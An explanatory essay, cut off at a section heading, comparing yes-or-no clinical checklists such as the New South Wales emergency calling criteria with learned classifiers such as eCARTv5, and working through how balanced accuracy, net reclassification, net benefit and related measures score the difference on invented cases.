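# Simple Checklists Against Learned Classifiers in Safety-Critical Decisions

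## Checklists, learned composites and the terms used to score them

Many safety decisions sort cases into two groups, such as patients who need the emergency team and those who don't, or chatbot messages that may pass and those that may not. A checklist does this by counting the yeses to a short list of yes-or-no questions. A learned composite uses a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases, often with dozens of inputs. *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists* (Zhang, Ustun and colleagues, 2021) traces the counting method to Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 studied which prisoners in Illinois succeeded on parole. Whether the fitted formula does better than the checklist, and by enough to matter, depends a good deal on how performance is measured.

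### One decision made two ways

A nurse on a general ward in New South Wales, Australia, has to decide whether to call the emergency team for an elderly patient. The patient is invented, but the rules for the decision are real. The patient is breathing 26 times a minute, with an oxygen saturation of 92%, a systolic blood pressure of 104 and a heart rate of 118.

The state's hospitals use a checklist. *In-hospital outcomes among older medical inpatients admitted to aged care wards* (Basic and Ní Chróinín, 2023) lists the criteria, which include a breathing rate under 5 or over 30, an oxygen saturation under 90%, a systolic pressure under 90 or over 200, a heart rate under 40 or over 140, seizures, and serious concern by staff or family. Under the policy now in force, NSW Health's *Recognition and management of patients who are deteriorating* (2025), the nurse must call the emergency team if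 a patient meets any one of them. This patient meets none, so the nurse does not have to call. The patient does meet two criteria on a milder list, for breathing and oxygen, so the nurse must talk to the nurse in charge about asking for a clinical review within 30 minutes. If the breathing rate rises to 31, the nurse must call the emergency team, even if everything else is normal.

Some American hospitals use a learned score for the same job. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, describe a model that takes 97 inputs from the electronic record, including vital signs, laboratory results, age, time of day and recent trends. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours, and updates it whenever a new observation reaches the record. The nurse cannot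 recalculate the score by hand. Churpek and colleagues report results for two alert thresholds, 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk. If our patient scores 95, a hospital that alerts at 93 sends someone, but one that alerts at 97 does not.

eCARTv5 gives the most weight to the highest breathing rate of the past day, the amount of oxygen delivered, the lowest systolic pressure of the past day and the heart rate. The Australian list covers roughly the same physiology. The two methods differ mostly in how they use the measurements.

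### Checklists and weighted scores

Write the answer to each question as a number x, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A checklist of N items raises a flag when

x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N ≥ M

Each item counts one point, and M is the number of points that triggers the flag. Computer scientists call this an M-of-N rule.

With M = 1, any single item is enough to trigger a flag, so the rule is a logical OR. The New South Wales emergency criteria work this way, and the arrangement is common. In *A physician-led medical emergency team increases the rate of medical interventions*, six of nine Korean hospitals triggered their teams on a single abnormal measurement. With M = N, the rule is a logical AND, which flags only when every item is true.

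Most of the interesting rules fall in between. One checklist that Zhang and colleagues derived predicts that a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days if at least three of six items hold: an admission in the past year, 14 or more bed days, a stay of eight days or longer, chronic or uncontrolled pain, mood problems in the past five years, and substance abuse in the past month. It flags a patient with an admission in the past year, a nine-day stay and chronic pain, but would not flag the same patient without the pain. Lowering M to 2 can only add flags, so it catches more real readmissions but also raises more false alarms. The person filling in the form also has less work, because they can stop at the second yes.

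Giving each item one point loses detail. Breathing rates of 31 and 45 earn the same point, and a rate of 30 earns none. A weighted score recovers some of this detail by giving items small whole-number points instead of one point each. Three British clinicians, Morgan, Williams and Wright, published the first such early warning score for hospital wards in 1997, according to *Monitoring Vital Signs*. Each vital sign earned 0 to 3 points depending on how far it was from normal. A heart rate of 111 to 129 earned 2. The best-known descendant of this score is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which sums points over seven observations. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* gives the bands: 0 to 4 points means low risk, 5 or 6 medium, and 7 or more high. Several mild abnormalities can therefore trigger an alarm together when none of them would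 alone.

A checklist can be equivalent to a weighted score. *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* describes a rule for pregnant patients that triggers on one markedly abnormal observation or two mildly abnormal ones. This is the same as a score that assigns 2 points to each markedly abnormal observation and 1 to each mildly abnormal one, with a threshold of 2.

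Staff can make mistakes when adding up points at the bedside. The review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* cites a study in which staff had miscalculated NEWS for 18.9% of patients, and a simulation in which only 11% of trained nurses calculated a similar score correctly. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, give the difficulty of this arithmetic as a reason to make every item worth one point.

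### Learned composites, and two contrasts that people tend to merge

A learned composite can start from raw inputs. eCARTv5 is a gradient-boosted model, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Churpek and colleagues fitted it to 901,491 hospital admissions. Nobody chose its cut-offs, and the weight it gives to a breathing rate can depend on the patient's age or the previous day's blood pressure. That flexibility is the main argument for such models. The current British score, NEWS2, is based on expert opinion, and *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* criticizes it for omitting age, frailty and laboratory results and for producing many false positives.

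The other kind of learned composite combines existing scores using weights fitted to data. A hospital might fit a regression to find the best weights for a NEWS total, a separate sepsis score and a nurse's rating of worry from 0 to 10. A company that screens messages to a chatbot could do the same with the outputs of several detectors. One of the Korean hospitals ran a single-measurement trigger alongside NEWS, but that combination was not learned, because combining the two involved no fitting to data. A simpler way to combine the same detectors is the rule "flag if any detector fires", and a fitted composite is only worth having if it improves on that rule.

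It's tempting to treat "simple against complex" and "hand-made against learned" as one contrast. They come apart, because a checklist can be learned from data too. Zhang and colleagues hand the choice of items and of M to an optimisation program. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues go further: a language model proposes candidate rules, a program tests each on patient data and discards the weak or redundant ones, another language-model step throws out rules that make no clinical sense, and a last one assembles a short list. The machinery is elaborate and the product fits on a card. One of their checklists, for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, has four items and flags at two:

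- lung function (FEV₁, the volume a patient can force out in one second, as a percentage of the predicted value) at least 15% below the patient's best of the past five years
- current FEV₁ at or below 50%
- current FEV₁ at or below 30%
- intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home

Anyone with lung function at 30% or below is also below 50%, so they score two points, which are enough on their own to raise the flag. This overlap gives very poor lung function extra weight without any multiplication.

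If boosted trees beat a committee's checklist, the gain might come from the trees' complexity or merely from their having been fitted to data. Testing a checklist learned from the same data would separate the two explanations, but many comparisons don't include one.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Every measure of a yes-or-no rule is calculated from the same table, which compares the rule's decisions with the truth. Here is an invented rule applied to 10,000 cases, of which 200 are truly unsafe.

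| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 980 | 1,120 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,820 | 8,880 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly unsafe (200 / 10,000 = 2%). Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of unsafe cases that the rule flags (140 / 200 = 0.70). Specificity is the share of safe cases that the rule does not flag (8,820 / 9,800 = 0.90). The false-alarm rate is one minus specificity (10%).

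Plain accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here (140 + 8,820) / 10,000, or 89.6%. A rule that never flags anything gets all 9,800 safe cases right and all 200 unsafe ones wrong, for an accuracy of 98%. It therefore scores higher than the first rule, which catches 70% of the unsafe cases.

Balanced accuracy (BA) avoids this problem by averaging sensitivity and specificity. The rule in the table has a BA of (0.70 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.80. Flagging no one has a BA of (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, as does flagging everyone or, on average, tossing a coin. The scikit-learn software library's *balanced_accuracy_score* uses the same definition and can rescale the score so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. For two-way decisions, the rescaled score equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, known as Youden's J. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues set their checklists' thresholds by maximising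 J, which also maximises BA.

BA gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. At 2% prevalence, among 10,000 cases, the first means 2 more unsafe cases caught and the second means 98 fewer false alarms, so BA treats one miss as equal to 49 false alarms. That weighting may be about right for a cardiac arrest and far too high for something milder. Incremental balanced accuracy, the change in BA over the checklist, uses the same weighting, whereas net benefit lets the user set it. BA also doesn't measure how often a flag is correct. In the table, 140 of 1,120 flags (12.5%) are correct. At 20% prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, BA would be unchanged but about 64% of flags would be correct.

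The "truth" columns may also mislabel some cases. For eCARTv5, an observation counts as unsafe if the patient dies on the ward or is transferred to intensive care within 24 hours. If a nurse calls for help early and the team stabilizes the patient on the ward, the alert is counted as a false alarm.

### Thresholds, and data from somewhere else

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. The threshold, together with its sensitivity and specificity, is the operating point. At a threshold of 93 or above, eCARTv5 caught 51.8% of the observations that preceded a deterioration, and 9.0% of its flags were correct. At 97, it caught 38.6%, and 14.2% of its flags were correct. A checklist with N items has at most N useful operating points, one for each value of M, so a fair comparison sometimes requires adjusting the learned score's threshold to match the checklist's sensitivity or specificity.

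The AUC (or AUROC) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. For eCARTv5 it was 0.834 in the main validation. The AUC covers all thresholds, including many that no hospital would use, so better performance at those thresholds can raise a model's AUC.

These figures mean little unless they come from held-out data, which are cases not used to fit the rule or choose its threshold. A flexible model can partly memorise the cases it was fitted to. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues hold out a fifth of the patients in each round for the final test. Churpek and colleagues use a harder test, fitting eCARTv5 in seven Illinois hospitals and validating it in 21 hospitals in other states.

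The harder test matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a classifier was built on and the cases it is later used on. Sepsis affected 27% of admissions in the Illinois data and 36% in the main validation, and one of the new health systems recorded breathing rates less often. The AUC ranged from 0.807 to 0.872 across the three systems. Shift can affect checklists too, since a cut-off that suits most adults can be wrong for a pregnant patient.

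### What a checklist has going for it

*Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital where the entire classifier was a large red poster on each ward, listing the conditions and a phone number to ring if any one of them held. It needed no server or data feed, and anyone who doubted a call could easily audit it afterwards by checking it against the poster.

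People can also challenge individual items on a checklist. If a chronic illness keeps a patient's observation permanently outside the normal range, NSW Health lets the senior doctor responsible change the calling criterion for that patient, with the reason written in the record. Changes for a short-term condition lapse after 12 hours at most. There is no obvious way to adjust one branch of a boosted model for a single patient in this way. The list also scales. The Clinical Excellence Commission, the state agency behind the New South Wales scheme, introduced it in 2010 and counts 225 acute public facilities that use it.

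These advantages don't make a checklist accurate, and Zhang and colleagues warn against adopting one solely because it is interpretable. A rule that misses half the dying patients is a bad rule even if everyone can read it. But a complex system gives up most of these advantages, so it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the complex system and treat the checklist as the comparator, the simpler method it has to beat. Complex systems don't always beat it. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared scores across seven hospital campuses and found that eCART clearly outranked the hand-calculated NEWS, but two other commercial scores did not.

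## Measuring what the complex classifier adds

Incremental balanced accuracy is the balanced accuracy (BA) of a system that includes the complex classifier minus the BA of the checklist alone. A search for the term turns up no standard definition, and the system can be either the classifier alone or the classifier and checklist together. A hospital that plans to replace its checklist with software needs the first measure, while one that plans to use both needs the second.

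Head-to-head difference = BA(composite alone) − BA(checklist alone)

Add-on difference = BA(checklist and composite together) − BA(checklist alone)

Different forms of an incremental figure can differ in size and even in sign on the same data, so a paper that reports one has to state which form it uses.

### One set of 10,000 cases

In an invented set of 10,000 cases, 200 are unsafe. The checklist catches 160 of the unsafe cases and raises false alarms on 980 of the 9,800 safe ones, so its sensitivity is 0.80, its specificity is 0.90 and its balanced accuracy is 0.85. The learned composite catches 180 and raises 1,568 false alarms, so its sensitivity is 0.90, its specificity is 0.84 and its balanced accuracy is 0.87. The head-to-head difference in balanced accuracy is +0.02.

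The +0.02 reflects 20 more unsafe cases caught and 588 more false alarms, or about 29 extra false alarms per extra catch. Readers can't work out these counts from the +0.02 alone, because a composite that caught 8 more unsafe cases with no extra false alarms would get the same score, as would one that caught as many as the checklist with 392 fewer false alarms. The people who answer the alarms would probably feel very differently about these three outcomes.

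For the add-on difference, one also has to know where the two methods agree.

| | Both flag | Checklist only | Composite only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (200) | 150 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Safe (9,800) | 668 | 312 | 900 | 7,920 |

If staff act whenever either method flags a case, they catch 190 unsafe cases and face 1,880 false alarms. BA rises to 0.879, an add-on difference of +0.029. If they act only when both methods flag a case, they catch 150 unsafe cases and face 668 false alarms. BA falls to 0.841, an add-on difference of −0.009. Both results come from the same composite, and a developer could get yet another by fitting a new model that takes the checklist's count as an additional input. An add-on difference therefore means little unless the reader knows the combining rule.

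The table also shows that replacing the checklist would mean missing 10 unsafe cases that it catches today. The head-to-head difference subtracts these from the 30 new catches. Someone should probably read those 10 cases individually, since they may be of a kind that the checklist was designed to catch.

### Youden's index and net reclassification

Two older statistics give the same information as the head-to-head difference. One is Youden's J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. Since balanced accuracy (BA) equals (J + 1)/2, a change in BA is half the change in J. Here J rises from 0.70 to 0.74.

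The other statistic comes from research on medical risk models, where the usual question is whether a new blood marker improves an existing model. Pencina and colleagues proposed the net reclassification improvement (NRI) in 2008. It tracks people whom the new model moves from one risk category to another. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* gives the formula:

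NRI = [P(up | event) − P(down | event)] + [P(down | no event) − P(up | no event)]

"Up" means a move to a higher risk category, and an event is the outcome the model is meant to predict. Suppose the only categories are flagged and not flagged. Going from the checklist to the composite moves 30 of the 200 unsafe cases up and 10 down, a net +0.10. Among the safe cases, 312 move down and 900 move up, a net −0.06. These sum to 0.04, the change in J, and half of that is the head-to-head difference. Statisticians have criticised the NRI for more than a decade, and whatever they have shown about the two-category version also applies to incremental balanced accuracy.

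### How far 200 unsafe cases go

A small gain, such as 0.02, might be luck. Both methods classified the same cases, so the uncertainty should come from a paired calculation. Each unsafe case scores +1 if only the composite caught it, −1 if only the checklist did, and 0 if they agreed. The average score over the 200 unsafe cases is (30 − 10)/200 = 0.10, which is the gain in sensitivity. The variance of the scores is the average square minus the square of the average, 40/200 − 0.10² = 0.19, so the standard error of the gain is √(0.19/200) = 0.031.

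For the safe cases, give +1 where only the composite was right and −1 where only the checklist was. The average is −0.06, the variance is 1,212/9,800 − 0.06² = 0.120, and the standard error is √(0.120/9,800) = 0.0035. BA averages the two parts, which come from separate groups of cases, so

SE = ½ × √(0.031² + 0.0035²) ≈ 0.016

The 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to +0.05. The composite could be slightly worse than the checklist or five points better. (An analyst who ignored the pairing would get a standard error of 0.018, so pairing helps a bit here. It helps more when the two methods agree more often.)

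The composite's gain in sensitivity has an interval of 0.04 to 0.16, and its loss of specificity has one of 0.053 to 0.067. There is little doubt that it catches more unsafe cases and raises more false alarms, but 200 unsafe cases are too few to establish whether the net effect on BA is positive. This is a reason to test sensitivity and specificity separately, as *Algorithm Versus Expert* did when it compared a model with surgeons at predicting who would improve after carpal tunnel surgery. It used McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where two methods disagree.

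The unsafe cases contribute about 99% of the variance, because their term is divided by 200 and the safe cases' term by 9,800. Adding a million safe cases would leave the standard error at 0.015. With the same pattern of disagreement, the interval around a gain of 0.02 would just exclude zero with about 460 unsafe cases. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size would require about 940, or some 47,000 cases in all at a prevalence of 2%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, mention an early rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 events for validating a model. The example's 200 unsafe cases meet that rule but are too few to distinguish a gain of 0.02 from zero.

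The add-on difference is a little clearer. For the "either" rule, its interval is about +0.004 to +0.054, which excludes zero. Adding a second method this way can only add flags, so the disagreements all run in one direction, which reduces noise. But an analyst who tries several combining rules and reports the best one will overstate the gain.

All of these intervals assume that cases are independent. Hospital data often break this assumption because one patient supplies many observations. For this sort of reason, *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), a study of automated checking of X-ray reports, computes the interval for its paired change in discrimination over patient groups.

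### When a tie counts as a match

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the checklist is just as good as the classifier, but researchers often describe it as "no significant difference", and readers take that to mean the two are equal. With 20 unsafe cases, a comparison of almost any two sensible methods would show no significant difference.

Before seeing the results, anyone who wants to claim that the checklist matches the composite has to set a non-inferiority margin, the most BA they would give up for the checklist's simplicity. The checklist passes if the top of the interval for composite minus checklist is below that margin. With a margin of 0.03, the checklist fails in the worked example because the interval reaches 0.05. The data therefore show neither that the composite is better nor that the checklist matches it. Even if the two had scored the same BA, with the same amount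 of disagreement, the interval would have reached about +0.03, so 200 unsafe cases are too few for a margin much tighter than that.

A margin on BA also shares BA's weakness, since a large rise in the miss rate can be masked by a fall in the false-alarm rate, or vice versa. Separate margins for misses and false alarms avoid this. The X-ray study does something similar for false alarms only, reporting the rise in their rate with a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is roughly the largest rise that is plausible given the data. In the worked example, that bound is 6.6 percentage points.

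### The price of a miss

At a prevalence of 2%, BA treats one miss as equal to 49 false alarms, because there are 49 safe cases for every unsafe one. In general:

false alarms per miss = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

The composite's extra catches cost about 29 false alarms each, which is under 49, so BA goes up.

Nobody chose the ratio of 49 false alarms to one miss. It follows from how rare unsafe cases are, which need not be related to how much harm a miss does. Van Calster and colleagues also distinguish prevalence, which describes the population, from the harm done by errors, which depends on the decision. BA would count one miss as equal to 4 false alarms at a prevalence of 20%, and to 999 at 0.1%.

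This can cause trouble when the test set has a different mix from the real traffic. Suppose a developer tests the two methods on equal numbers of safe and unsafe messages. The composite catches 10 more of every 100 unsafe messages and raises 6 more false alarms per 100 safe ones, which looks worthwhile. If only one real message in a thousand is unsafe, the same composite raises about 600 extra false alarms for each extra catch. BA improves by 0.02 in both settings because it doesn't depend on prevalence. That is usually considered a strength, and for some purposes it is, but this developer needs to know how many extra false alarms come with each extra catch, which does depend on prevalence.

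One repair is to weight sensitivity and specificity unequally. *Biomarkers selection and combination based on the weighted Youden index* (2025) does this, using a weight of 0.6 in its real-data example, where 0.5 would give the ordinary Youden's index. The weight is hard to choose. If prevalence is 2% and a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, sensitivity should get a weight of 0.28 and specificity 0.72. Few people would guess those weights, and many would think an analyst who used them didn't care about misses.

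### Net benefit

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the relative value of catches and false alarms from a single decision. Let P be the profit from acting on a truly unsafe case and L the loss from acting on a safe one. If the chance that a case is unsafe is p, acting is worthwhile when pP > (1 − p)L. The break-even chance t, called the threshold probability, satisfies t/(1 − t) = L/P. A doctor who would act on any risk above 5% in effect values one catch as much as avoiding 19 false alarms, and one who would act above 2% values it as much as avoiding 49.

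Net benefit uses those odds as the weight on false alarms. In the form given by *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t)

*Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* traces the net benefit formula to Peirce in 1884. Vickers and Elkin used it in 2006 to develop decision curve analysis, which plots each model's net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares it with that of flagging everyone and flagging no one.

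At a threshold of 2%, the checklist's net benefit is 0.0160 − 0.0020 = 0.0140 and the composite's is 0.0180 − 0.0032 = 0.0148. At 5%, the checklist has 0.0108 and the composite 0.0097. Multiplied by 10,000, these become catches after a deduction for false alarms:

| Rule | Unsafe caught | False alarms | BA | Net catches at 2% | Net catches at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 160 | 980 | 0.850 | 140 | 108 |
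| Composite | 180 | 1,568 | 0.870 | 148 | 97 |
| Either flags | 190 | 1,880 | 0.879 | 152 | 91 |
| Both flag | 150 | 668 | 0.841 | 136 | 115 |
| Flag everyone | 200 | 9,800 | 0.500 | 0 | −316 |

The composite performs better at a 2% threshold and the checklist at 5%. They perform equally well at about 3.3%, where one correct detection counts as much as 29.4 false alarms.

At a 2% threshold the ranking is the same as BA's, because the threshold equals the prevalence and the formula reduces to prevalence × J. At 5% the order of the four real rules reverses completely. Requiring both flags, which had a negative add-on difference, becomes the best choice for anyone who accepts that threshold's trade-off of 19 false alarms for one catch.

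These gaps are also uncertain. If prevalence is fixed at 2%, the 95% interval for the composite's net catches minus the checklist's is about −4 to +20 at the 2% threshold and −24 to +2 at the 5% threshold. The comparison also keeps both methods at fixed operating points. A composite with its cutoff tuned for the 5% threshold would flag fewer cases and might outperform the checklist.

Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, prefer the improvement in net benefit as a single-number summary of what a new predictor adds. Many studies don't report it. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, most studies of machine learning for cardiac surgery still don't include decision curves, and a large comparison that did include one found that machine learning had only a modest advantage over the established score.

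### Other measures on the same cases

The measures that papers report most often give conflicting results for the worked example. The table below gives four of them, first at the original prevalence of 2% and then for a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. Sensitivity and specificity are the same throughout.

| Measure | Checklist, 2% unsafe | Composite, 2% unsafe | Checklist, 50% unsafe | Composite, 50% unsafe |
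|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| F1 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct flags, FP false alarms and FN misses. The formula omits safe cases that a method correctly leaves unflagged. F1 is higher for the checklist at 2% prevalence and higher for the composite at 50%, so a developer could change which method scores higher by changing the prevalence in the test set.

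The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the flags and the truth. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* explains that a high MCC guarantees that sensitivity and specificity are high, that most flags are correct and that most unflagged cases are safe. A high BA guarantees the first two and only one of the others. The checklist here has a BA of 0.85 although only 14% of its flags are correct, which is a fair argument against quoting BA alone. But which classifier has the higher MCC also depends on the proportion of unsafe cases, and MCC doesn't account for how harmful a miss is. Van Calster and colleagues add that its value is hard to interpret.

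A different problem with AUC is that it gives equal weight to every share of cases flagged. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, shows that it equals one half plus an average of J over all cutoffs, weighted in this way. Flagging the top 80% counts as much as flagging the top 10%, even though staff in the worked example follow up only 11% or 17% of cases.

The statistician David Hand raised an older objection, which Baranovski also discusses. AUC can be read as an average over different weights given to a miss, and on that reading each model gets its own set of weights, determined by its own scores. Baranovski answers that AUC treats all models alike when taken as a measure of ranking. Van Calster and colleagues also see no grounds for calling AUC misleading, since it measures only how well a model separates the two groups, but they say that no AUC is high enough to make a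 model "useful". *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on testing differences in net benefit, describes two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The model with the higher AUC was somewhat miscalibrated, meaning that its stated risks didn't match the observed rates, so a doctor couldn't choose between the models from their AUCs alone.

Comparing AUCs can also put a yes-or-no checklist at a disadvantage. The checklist's AUC equals (sensitivity + specificity)/2, which is its balanced accuracy, while a scored composite's AUC is computed over its whole curve. If a paper reports an AUC of, say, 0.92 for the composite and 0.85 for the checklist, some of the gap may arise only because the checklist has one operating point.

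Reclassification indices with three or more categories can give more detail than a yes-or-no comparison, but researchers have to choose the categories. Takahara, Katakami and colleagues (2013) warn in *Risk categorization for calculating net reclassification improvement* that many medical fields have no established set of three, which lets researchers pick convenient ones. The formula also counts every upward move equally, even when doctors would do the same thing in both categories.

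A more serious criticism is that the index can be positive when the added marker is useless. Pepe, Fang and colleagues, in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, describe a proof that this can happen when the model is miscalibrated. The literature review *Net reclassification improvement* (2014) is milder. It examined 67 publications in leading clinical journals, found incomplete reporting, wrong calculations and common misinterpretations, and gives advice on avoiding them. Such errors may account for a lot of the bad results in print, but correct calculation doesn't prevent the problem that Pepe and colleagues describe. Kerr and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to report the event and non-event parts separately. In the worked example these are +0.10 and −0.06, and readers can weight them by how much each kind of error matters.

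Cost curves, which Drummond and Holte described in 2006, need no single price. Petty (2025), in *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*, presents them as a way to choose a classifier for safety-critical use before the operating conditions are known. A common version puts prevalence and the costs of the two errors together in one number:

x = prevalence × cost of a miss / [prevalence × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × cost of a false alarm]

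The expected cost of a rule, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is then a straight line:

cost = miss rate × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

The checklist's line runs from 0.10 at x = 0 to 0.20 at x = 1, and the composite's from 0.16 to 0.10. They cross at x = 0.375, and the checklist has the lower cost to the left of that point. BA corresponds to x = 0.5, where the costs are 0.15 for the checklist and 0.13 for the composite, each equal to one minus that classifier's BA. The plot makes it easy to see how much the conclusion depends on the setting. But the x-axis combines how common unsafe cases are with how bad it is to miss one, so readers have to calculate where their own setting falls. The plot also assumes that the two error rates stay the same when prevalence changes, and they may not.

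### The quarrel over balanced accuracy

Van Calster and colleagues advise against balanced accuracy in medicine because it is "improper". A measure is proper if, on average, no model can score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. Balanced accuracy is proper only when the decision threshold equals the prevalence. The group recommends a core set of AUC, a calibration plot, a clinical utility measure such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for each outcome group. The journal version of the guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps that list.

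Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the fault with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer properly treated. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, sensitivity rose and specificity fell. Net benefit did not get worse, but balanced accuracy and most of the other summary classification measures did. Net benefit and balanced accuracy disagree because they weight a missed cancer differently. With almost half of the women having cancer, balanced accuracy counts a miss as about 1.06 false alarms, while the surgeons' threshold counts it as 9. A team that selected models by balanced accuracy could therefore have rejected the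 correction.

It is less clear how much miscalibration matters for checklists, because a checklist gives no probabilities. If both operating points are fixed in advance, the objection seems to reduce to the one about trading missed cases against false alarms, and reporting sensitivity and specificity mostly answers it. The miscalibration objection applies in full when a developer uses the composite's predicted risk to set its cutoff.

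*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) defends the measure for a different use, which is comparing how often language models produce, for example, unsafe outputs when a classifier (a "judge") labels them. If the true rate is x, the judge reports a rate of sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x). A true difference Δx between two models therefore appears as J × Δx, where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a judge with a higher J shrinks the difference less. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy (BA) gave the best ranking of models 75% of the time, against 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1. In one real case, with 1,000 responses of which 8.3% were violations, the judge with the higher BA caught 16 more violations but also raised 64 more false alarms, and the other judge had higher accuracy and F1.

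This is a good argument for their purpose, although it leaves out sampling noise. Suppose two chatbots produce unsafe outputs at true rates of 2% and 4%. The measured gap is 1.40 percentage points with the worked example's checklist as the judge, and 1.48 with the composite. But the composite flags more outputs, both safe and unsafe, which makes its measured rates noisier. It would need about 25% more outputs than the checklist to separate the two chatbots equally well, despite its higher BA. Collot and colleagues drew the true rates in their simulation from between 1% and 50% and gave the judges random error rates, so their average result may not hold for rare behaviour and two fairly good judges. They also say that a safety team may care more about very high recall, and that BA should be reported with the full table of errors.

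Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli argue in *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms* that the usual metrics were not designed with safety in mind, and that misses should stay below a level of risk fixed in advance. Their objection applies to every difference in this section. For an intrusion detector in a car's internal network, they derived an acceptable level of 0.01 from the relevant safety standards. If that is a limit on the share of attacks missed, the checklist's miss rate in the worked example is 20 times the limit and the composite's is 10 times.

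## Eight-item checklists against regression and boosted trees in seven clinical tasks

For each of seven clinical tasks, Zhang and colleagues searched for the most accurate checklist of at most eight items. They compared it with two models fitted to the same data: logistic regression, which gives each input its own weight, and XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees. The checklist roughly matched the better of the two models on four tasks and scored more than two points lower in balanced accuracy (BA) on the other three. Some of these results are weaker evidence than they look because of where the labels came from and how the researchers prepared the data.

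### Searching for the best checklist

Even a short questionnaire allows a huge number of checklists. One of the tasks uses 20 questions about trauma symptoms, each with four possible cut-offs, which gives about 8 billion ways to pick eight questions and a cut-off for each, even before choosing M, the number of yes answers needed to raise a flag. An older shortcut is to fit a regression and give one point to each item that stays in the model. Zhang and colleagues instead write the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers.

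Let λⱼ be 1 if candidate item j goes on the list and 0 if it doesn't. The program looks for the values of λ and M that minimise

misses + W × false alarms + ε₁ × N + ε₂ × M

W is the weight of a false alarm relative to a miss, and by default it is 1. The two ε terms are so small that they only break ties between equally accurate lists, first in favor of fewer items (N) and then in favor of a smaller M.

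To count the mistakes, the program gives each patient a marker z, which is 1 if the checklist gets that patient wrong. Two constraints tie z to the patient's points, with B standing for a large constant:

for an unsafe patient, B × z ≥ M − points

for a safe patient, B × z ≥ points − M + 1

Suppose M is 3. For an unsafe patient with one point, the right-hand side is 2, so z must be 1 and the program counts a miss. With four points, the right-hand side is −1, so z can be 0, and minimisation sets it to 0. For a safe patient with three points, the right-hand side of the other constraint is 1, so the program counts a false alarm.

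Inputs such as age need a cut-off before they can become yes-or-no items. For each input, the program receives several candidate cut-offs, usually the four that divide patients into fifths, and may put at most one of them on the list. It therefore chooses the cut-offs and items together. The choice of cut-offs can matter more than the choice between a checklist and a complex model. The checklist for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) misclassified 17.1% of test cases when every cut-off was fixed at the median, but only 0.5% when the cut-offs were chosen during training. For heart disease the error fell from 28.8% to 16.7%, though on two other tasks it rose slightly.

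Letting M vary also helped. The New South Wales emergency criteria trigger on any single item, and Zhang and colleagues fitted lists of that kind too. Those lists had an error of 29.1% for heart disease, against 16.7% when M could vary, and 37.8% against 29.2% for deaths in intensive care. With the same candidate cut-offs, the full program beat the older regression shortcut by more than four points on two tasks and by 1.5 or less on four, and did slightly worse on heart disease.

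### The optimality gap

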